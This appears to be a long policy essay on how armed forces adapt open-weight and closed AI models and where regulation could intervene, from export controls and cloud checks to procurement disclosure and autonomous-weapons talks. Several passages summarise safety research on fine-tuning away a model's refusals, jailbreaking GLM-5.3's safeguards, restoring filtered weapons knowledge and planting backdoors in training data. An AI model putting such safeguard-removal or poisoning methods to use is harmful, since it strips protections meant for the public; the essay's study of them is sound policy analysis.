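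The US armed forces can therefore have a government edition of a model that the government has kept from everyone else. For them, control over the largest models is more of an advantage than a limit. Early access might let them start testing a model a month before ordinary customers get it, although the framework may be meant only for safety checks.

A foreign army, even an American ally's, that relied on an American company's cloud service could have lost access without warning in June, when the Commerce Department imposed restrictions. Four days later, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2, which no government can switch off. Such restrictions give cautious allies a reason to build on open weights, even when closed models are better.

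Cyber Security News argues from a narrow comparison that GLM-5.2 undermined the restrictions. In that comparison, GLM-5.2 found one common kind of website flaw slightly more accurately than Mythos and at about a sixth of the cost, but on ExploitBench, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

### When an army with only open weights catches up

Suppose a company releases a closed model with a new ability on 1 January 2027. One army buys a government edition, which takes two months to be approved for its secure network. Another army can use only open weights, so it has to wait for an open-weight model with the same ability, then spend a month adapting and testing it and two months getting it approved. The table shows when each army could start using the ability if open-weight models lag by three months or by twelve.

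| Step | Three-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases the closed model | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Army with the government edition can use it | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| An open-weight model reaches the same ability | 1 April 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Army with open weights finishes adapting it | 1 May 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| Army with open weights can use it | 1 July 2027 | 1 April 2028 |

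The army with open weights is four months behind in the first case and thirteen months behind in the second. It could save a month by skipping the adaptation, and for many tasks it should.

Three months is realistic only for an army that can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. A headquarters with a large classified server could run it, but a unit in the field could not.

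A twelve-month lag is closer to what a unit in the field would face. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less. The study relied on benchmarks, so it may overstate the abilities of small models as much as other public tests do. The twelve-month estimate would also fit an army that cares about the abilities in which private tests show the longest lag.

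The closed models keep improving in the meantime. If the length of the hacking tasks they can complete keeps doubling every 5.7 months, an army whose model is four months behind can give it tasks about 60% as long as the newest closed model can handle. At thirteen months behind, the figure is about 20%. The army eventually obtains each ability, but it stays behind for as long as progress continues. The lag matters more if the army is competing with someone who has the newer model.

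### Which tasks need the newest models

Most of the work described in the purchase notices and contracts does not need frontier ability. A model from 2025 can translate and summarise reports, draft documents and answer questions about doctrine, and retrieval usually improves the answers more than a newer model would. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, forecasts that businesses will increasingly use open-weight models to automate repetitive tasks. Military offices have many such tasks. Target recognition on drones needs recent labelled footage and depends even less on who controls the largest language models.

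Open-weight models can also build some attacks. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes for the Firefox browser. It built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 of computing each. Each attack let an attacker read a user's files and steal passwords once the user visited a web page. An army that can do this gains little from a better model if its targets are slow to update their software.

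Frontier ability matters more when the opponent has it too. If a defender's model finds a flaw first, the company can fix it before an attacker with a weaker model can use it. GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at locating known flaws but is well behind at exploiting them. In a six-hour test that eWeek describes, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247. The security company Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was a record for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

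Long jobs that require judgement probably belong in the same group. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research reports. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks and fell short on open-ended ones, while the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Staff officers do much similar work, but the sample is small and none of the tasks was military.

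Even the best model in WARBENCH was not good enough to plan against an enemy who feeds it false reports. If a future model can handle deception, the first army to get it could have a real advantage, and a delay of even four months might decide a campaign.

### The case for keeping the limits

Those who still want to restrict the most capable models can argue that their aim is delay. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before anyone else had a comparable model. A later military derivative cannot use the flaws they fixed. Anthropic benefits when people think its caution is worthwhile, but AISI, which sells nothing, also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

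The delay is also longest for some of the most damaging abilities. In July, Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, but it still achieved full control in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Uren (2026) had therefore been premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already made the restrictions pointless. That argument looked much stronger after GLM-5.3 arrived in August, but by then the restrictions had given defenders about four months.

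Withholding a model also preserves safeguards that would be lost if it were published. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but none of them worked on the protected Claude models. Withholding a model would not stop an army that has a government edition with fewer refusals, but it does make misuse harder for an army that has to use the public version of a closed model, because the company can notice the misuse and close the account.

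Supporters can also point out that limits on pretraining would apply to open-weight models too if governments enforced them through chips. Later training greatly improved GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but each started from a large base model that Zhipu and Moonshot needed a lot of hardware to pretrain. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A shortage of chips also limits how many agents an army can run and how often they can retry, which fine-tuning cannot fix. But enforcement is imperfect, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

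This is a good case for chip controls and for restricting access to the newest models for some months, but a much weaker one for limiting only American developers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were tuning their open-weight models for cyber work while some American companies slowed their releases over security risks. If American companies stopped at their present level, Chinese developers would probably reach it within a year, and every army could then download the best model in the world. Chinese developers might slow down as they got close, because distillation would help them less once there was no better model to copy.

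A limit that also covered Chinese developers would cap the capability of future military versions. It would need China's agreement or much tighter control of chips, and it could not lower that capability below that of models already public. Any army that has saved the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep training and running them whatever governments decide later.

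## Where else could a rule catch military adaptation?

Governments could also regulate military adaptation when a developer publishes a model, when its weights cross a border, when someone rents chips, when an army buys a system, or when soldiers use it. Rules on buying and use are the most promising, because a buyer or a commander knows what the model is for, while a developer or a cloud company usually has to guess.

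| Point | Who would have duties | What a regulator could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | The developer | Tests before publication, and the choice of training data |
| Transfer abroad | The developer or exporter | Licence applications for weights |
| Cloud computing | The company renting out chips | The customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours |
| Procurement | The defence ministry or its contractor | Tenders, contracts and test results |
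| Use | The armed forces | Weapon reviews, orders and strikes |

### Testing a model in its worst form before release

Anyone can retrain published weights, so a regulator who tests only the published version learns little about what a determined user could make of it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained it themselves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. At the median B200 price, a million dollars buys about 150,000 chip-hours, roughly 900 times what the South Korean project SALUTE used.

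The researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version learned to search the web and to find errors that another OpenAI model had planted in laboratory instructions. The hacking version practised on 264 puzzles that required breaking into a system to find hidden text.

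The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the rest. The hacking version barely improved, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained models did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field.

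This is a much better test than counting how often the released model refuses, but its result can go out of date. OpenAI's researchers found that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. A year later, though, Zhipu greatly improved its own model's hacking with further training alone. A developer that discovers such a method after releasing a model's weights cannot recall them. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could gradually reach a dangerous level.

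The test covered only biology and hacking. Armed forces use hacking too, but a model could pass this test and still be very useful for intelligence analysis, planning or logistics. Within months, EdgeRunner AI turned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in the same release, into a military assistant.

Adding a logistics test would not help much, because nobody could set a sensible failing score. A model that can schedule lorries for a supermarket can help schedule them for a brigade. A targeting test would have a similar problem, since finding vehicles in aerial images is also useful for disaster relief.

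### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer could instead try to leave little dangerous knowledge in the model for retraining to bring out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, after removing text related to biological weapons from the training data for some of the models. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main collection. A milder filter sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

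The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biology questions related to weapons, they did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred. By the usual formula, the attack took about

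6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (305 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP,

about as much as the estimate for ChatBIT. So filtering can withstand a fine-tune of the size that some military projects have used, at least for this kind of knowledge and for fairly weak models.

Models trained on filtered data could still use an answer when a retrieved passage in the prompt contained it. An additional safeguard stopped this, but every defence failed when attackers combined retraining with retrieval. Partial filtering may achieve even less, since OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores.

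For ordinary military tasks, an army already has the documents that a developer might leave out of pretraining. The US Army publishes its manuals, and a retrieval system can give the model the relevant page. Removing doctrine from pretraining would therefore hinder historians and journalists more than armies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies. Planning a convoy also depends on arithmetic, geography and common sense, which a developer cannot remove without making the model much worse for everyone else.

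### Controlling the export of weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced a short-lived rule requiring licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the department reasoned that exporting advanced models anywhere, even to allies, increased the risk that countries such as China would obtain them. Companies based in close allied countries could still qualify for an exception.

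The rule did not cover published weights, because the department judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. It also left out any closed model weaker than the best open one. This was reasonable, since requiring a licence to export a weaker model would protect little, but it meant that the rule would have covered fewer closed models each time a better open-weight model was released. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

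Keeping the rule would not have prevented any of the Chinese military projects described so far. ChatBIT started from published weights, and training its base model took less than a thousandth of the threshold compute. PLA Unit 96941 trained a model on answers from GPT-3.5, which doesn't require access to the weights. Controls on closed weights are still useful because a stolen or exported copy of a leading model would let a foreign army skip the wait for an open-weight equivalent. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, so it can act against particular models without a standing rule.

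China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies and, unlike compute thresholds, includes a test of purpose. It would prohibit the export of AI agents that serve national defence, and of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The controls could therefore cover a small military fine-tune, whatever its training compute.

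The test for general models seems to depend partly on performance, since DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as top-ranked. A ranking can identify a strong model that took little computing power to train, but it would miss a mediocre general model with detailed knowledge of one army's doctrine.

China's draft is also lenient on open models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The controls also do not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters already had to register certain transfers while awaiting the final rules.

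DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said AI companies could continue selling abroad. So the draft does not seem to end the supply of Chinese open weights. But if developers need even a simplified licence for new releases, the Chinese government could delay a model it considered too useful to foreign armies. That could affect projects like SALUTE, which started from Alibaba's Qwen, although they would keep the models they had already downloaded.

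Export controls also don't cover armed forces that use models from their own country, because no export takes place when the PLA installs a DeepSeek model or the Pentagon receives Claude.

### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud companies can see who pays for computing power, how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. In May 2025 the department warned companies that they might need a licence to provide computing power if they knew a customer would train a model for military intelligence in a country such as China.

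Such rules could catch a very large project, because a cloud company would notice a new customer who wanted as many chip-hours as DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1.

A cloud provider would have little reason to notice a project like SALUTE, which needed two or three chips for about three days. A start-up fine-tuning a customer service chatbot might place the same order. The provider could distinguish them only by reading the training data, which most customers would refuse to allow, or by recognising the customer's name. But the name may not reveal military involvement. Half of ChatBIT's developers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, so an order in the institute's name would not have revealed the Academy of Military Sciences' part.

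An army can also avoid the cloud completely by using its own chips. Four were enough for a model like the US Army's TRACLM. A rule requiring every owner of four chips to report how they used them would cover a huge number of laboratories and small companies, and the army could claim an exemption.

Customer checks make more sense for closed models, because a company that offers fine-tuning through an API receives the training examples and can look for military material in them. The company still has to decide which armies it wants as customers. It can also look for distillation, as Anthropic did before it accused Chinese companies of copying Claude.

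### Requiring disclosure from military buyers

Most of what outsiders know about military adaptation comes from purchasing records. Tenders showed the PLA's move to DeepSeek, its request for sixteen restricted Nvidia chips and its interest in automated cyberattacks. In the United States, the disputed clause about OpenAI's refusals became public only because The Intercept sued. None of this evidence depended on how much computing anyone had used.

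Disclosure rules could make such information available more regularly. A defence ministry could require its contractors to record the base model, any further training, any change to what the model refuses to do, and the results of independent tests. Inspectors or legislators with security clearances could see the full record, and the public could see a shorter one. Such a record would probably have settled whether OpenAI accepted the disputed clause. It would also show when a contractor switched to a new base model without repeating the tests.

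The United States already requires civilian agencies to publish annual inventories of how they use AI. The requirement excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but extending it to routine military uses, such as drafting documents or planning maintenance, would reveal little to an enemy.

A disclosure rule that covered only contracts would miss work that an army does itself. The US Army made TRACLM from free weights and its own manuals, so there was no model purchase to disclose. The rule would have to cover systems in use too. Governments would still keep their most sensitive projects secret, and no outside body could make the PLA publish more than it wants to. If foreign analysts learn too much from its tenders, it may publish fewer of them.

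### Should armies keep their models separate?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial models may be unsuitable for any military use. It says the debate about AI and security has focused on whether a future model might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This focus, it argues, led policymakers towards compute thresholds and limits on publishing weights, while armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

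Khlaaf and colleagues recommend that governments consider separating military models from commercial ones and keeping personal data out of training, for two main reasons. First, companies train commercial models on personal information from the web and data brokers. An army or its enemy could use what the models have learned to identify and track people, and no known method reliably removes that information. Second, commercial models are hard to secure. Attackers can plant harmful text on websites that developers later use for training, or build in behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. An army cannot rule out such tampering because nobody can trace all the data and human labour behind a commercial model.

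The point about traceability is convincing. The Army's developers missed the false statements that led TRACLM to claim OpenAI had created it, so they could hardly find carefully hidden text among the trillions of tokens used to train their base model.

The claim that controls on weights are futile is weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that attackers can extract a model's parameters through an API. But in one study they cite, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered only the final layer of some OpenAI models. Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, but this doesn't give them its weights.

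Their main examples of harm also come from a different kind of AI. Lavender, which the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, is not a foundation model, as they acknowledge. It shows how personal data and unreliable predictions can lead to deaths, but an army can cause such deaths without a commercial language model, so separation would not prevent them.

Supporters of adoption reply that an army building everything itself would get worse models, and get them later. Few armies could afford to pretrain a leading system, and even TRACLM did no better on Army exam questions than a newer general model. The White House sided with them in June 2026, when it told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Supporters can add that the Pentagon tests models before approving them and that most military uses have little to do with targeting.

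Khlaaf and colleagues have doubts about separation too. A military-only model would still make mistakes, and an enemy who saw its answers might still extract secrets from it. If its developers pretrained it on the open web, it would also still be vulnerable to planted text.

A reasonable compromise would be to require much stricter proof of origin for models that help choose targets than for models that help with travel forms. Few commercial models could meet a strict standard now, so the rule would keep most of them out of targeting for some time. Commanders who already use them this way would object, but their objection is weak unless they can show that the models make fewer mistakes than the people or software they replace.

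### Limiting what armed forces do with AI

Rules on how a weapon is used apply whether its software took 10^19 or 10^26 FLOP to train. The best-known proposals concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

By March 2026 the talks involved 128 states, which had to agree by consensus on a non-binding text, according to Le Poidevin (2026) of Reuters. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned that technology would overtake them if they waited. The United States and Russia were among those opposing new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough.

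On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The decision is progress after 13 years of talks, but it does not yet restrict any weapon.

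The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), which had urged states to act at the November meeting, cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. States prohibited those lasers before armies used them widely. That is encouraging, but autonomy is already valuable to armies whose drones face jamming, so they will be more reluctant to give it up than they were to give up the lasers.

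A rule requiring human approval of drone strikes is harder to check than a ban on blinding lasers. A blinding laser is a recognisable device, while the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting. An inspector with a captured drone might find the vision model on its chip but be unable to tell whether a person approved a particular strike. A treaty could require drones to keep tamper-resistant records of these approvals, but a government would have to agree to show them to outsiders.

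A rule on autonomous weapons would probably not cover a chatbot that recommends targets to an officer. Claude could reportedly help identify targets in Iran without being an autonomous weapon, as long as people made the decisions. The rule would also not cover cyberattacks or surveillance unless states wrote it much more broadly. Separate agreements can cover other decisions. AsiaOne notes that the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. That commitment does not depend on which model either side uses.

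Human approval may also be a weak check in practice. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was male. A useful rule would therefore have to specify what an officer must check before approving a strike and how long that should take.
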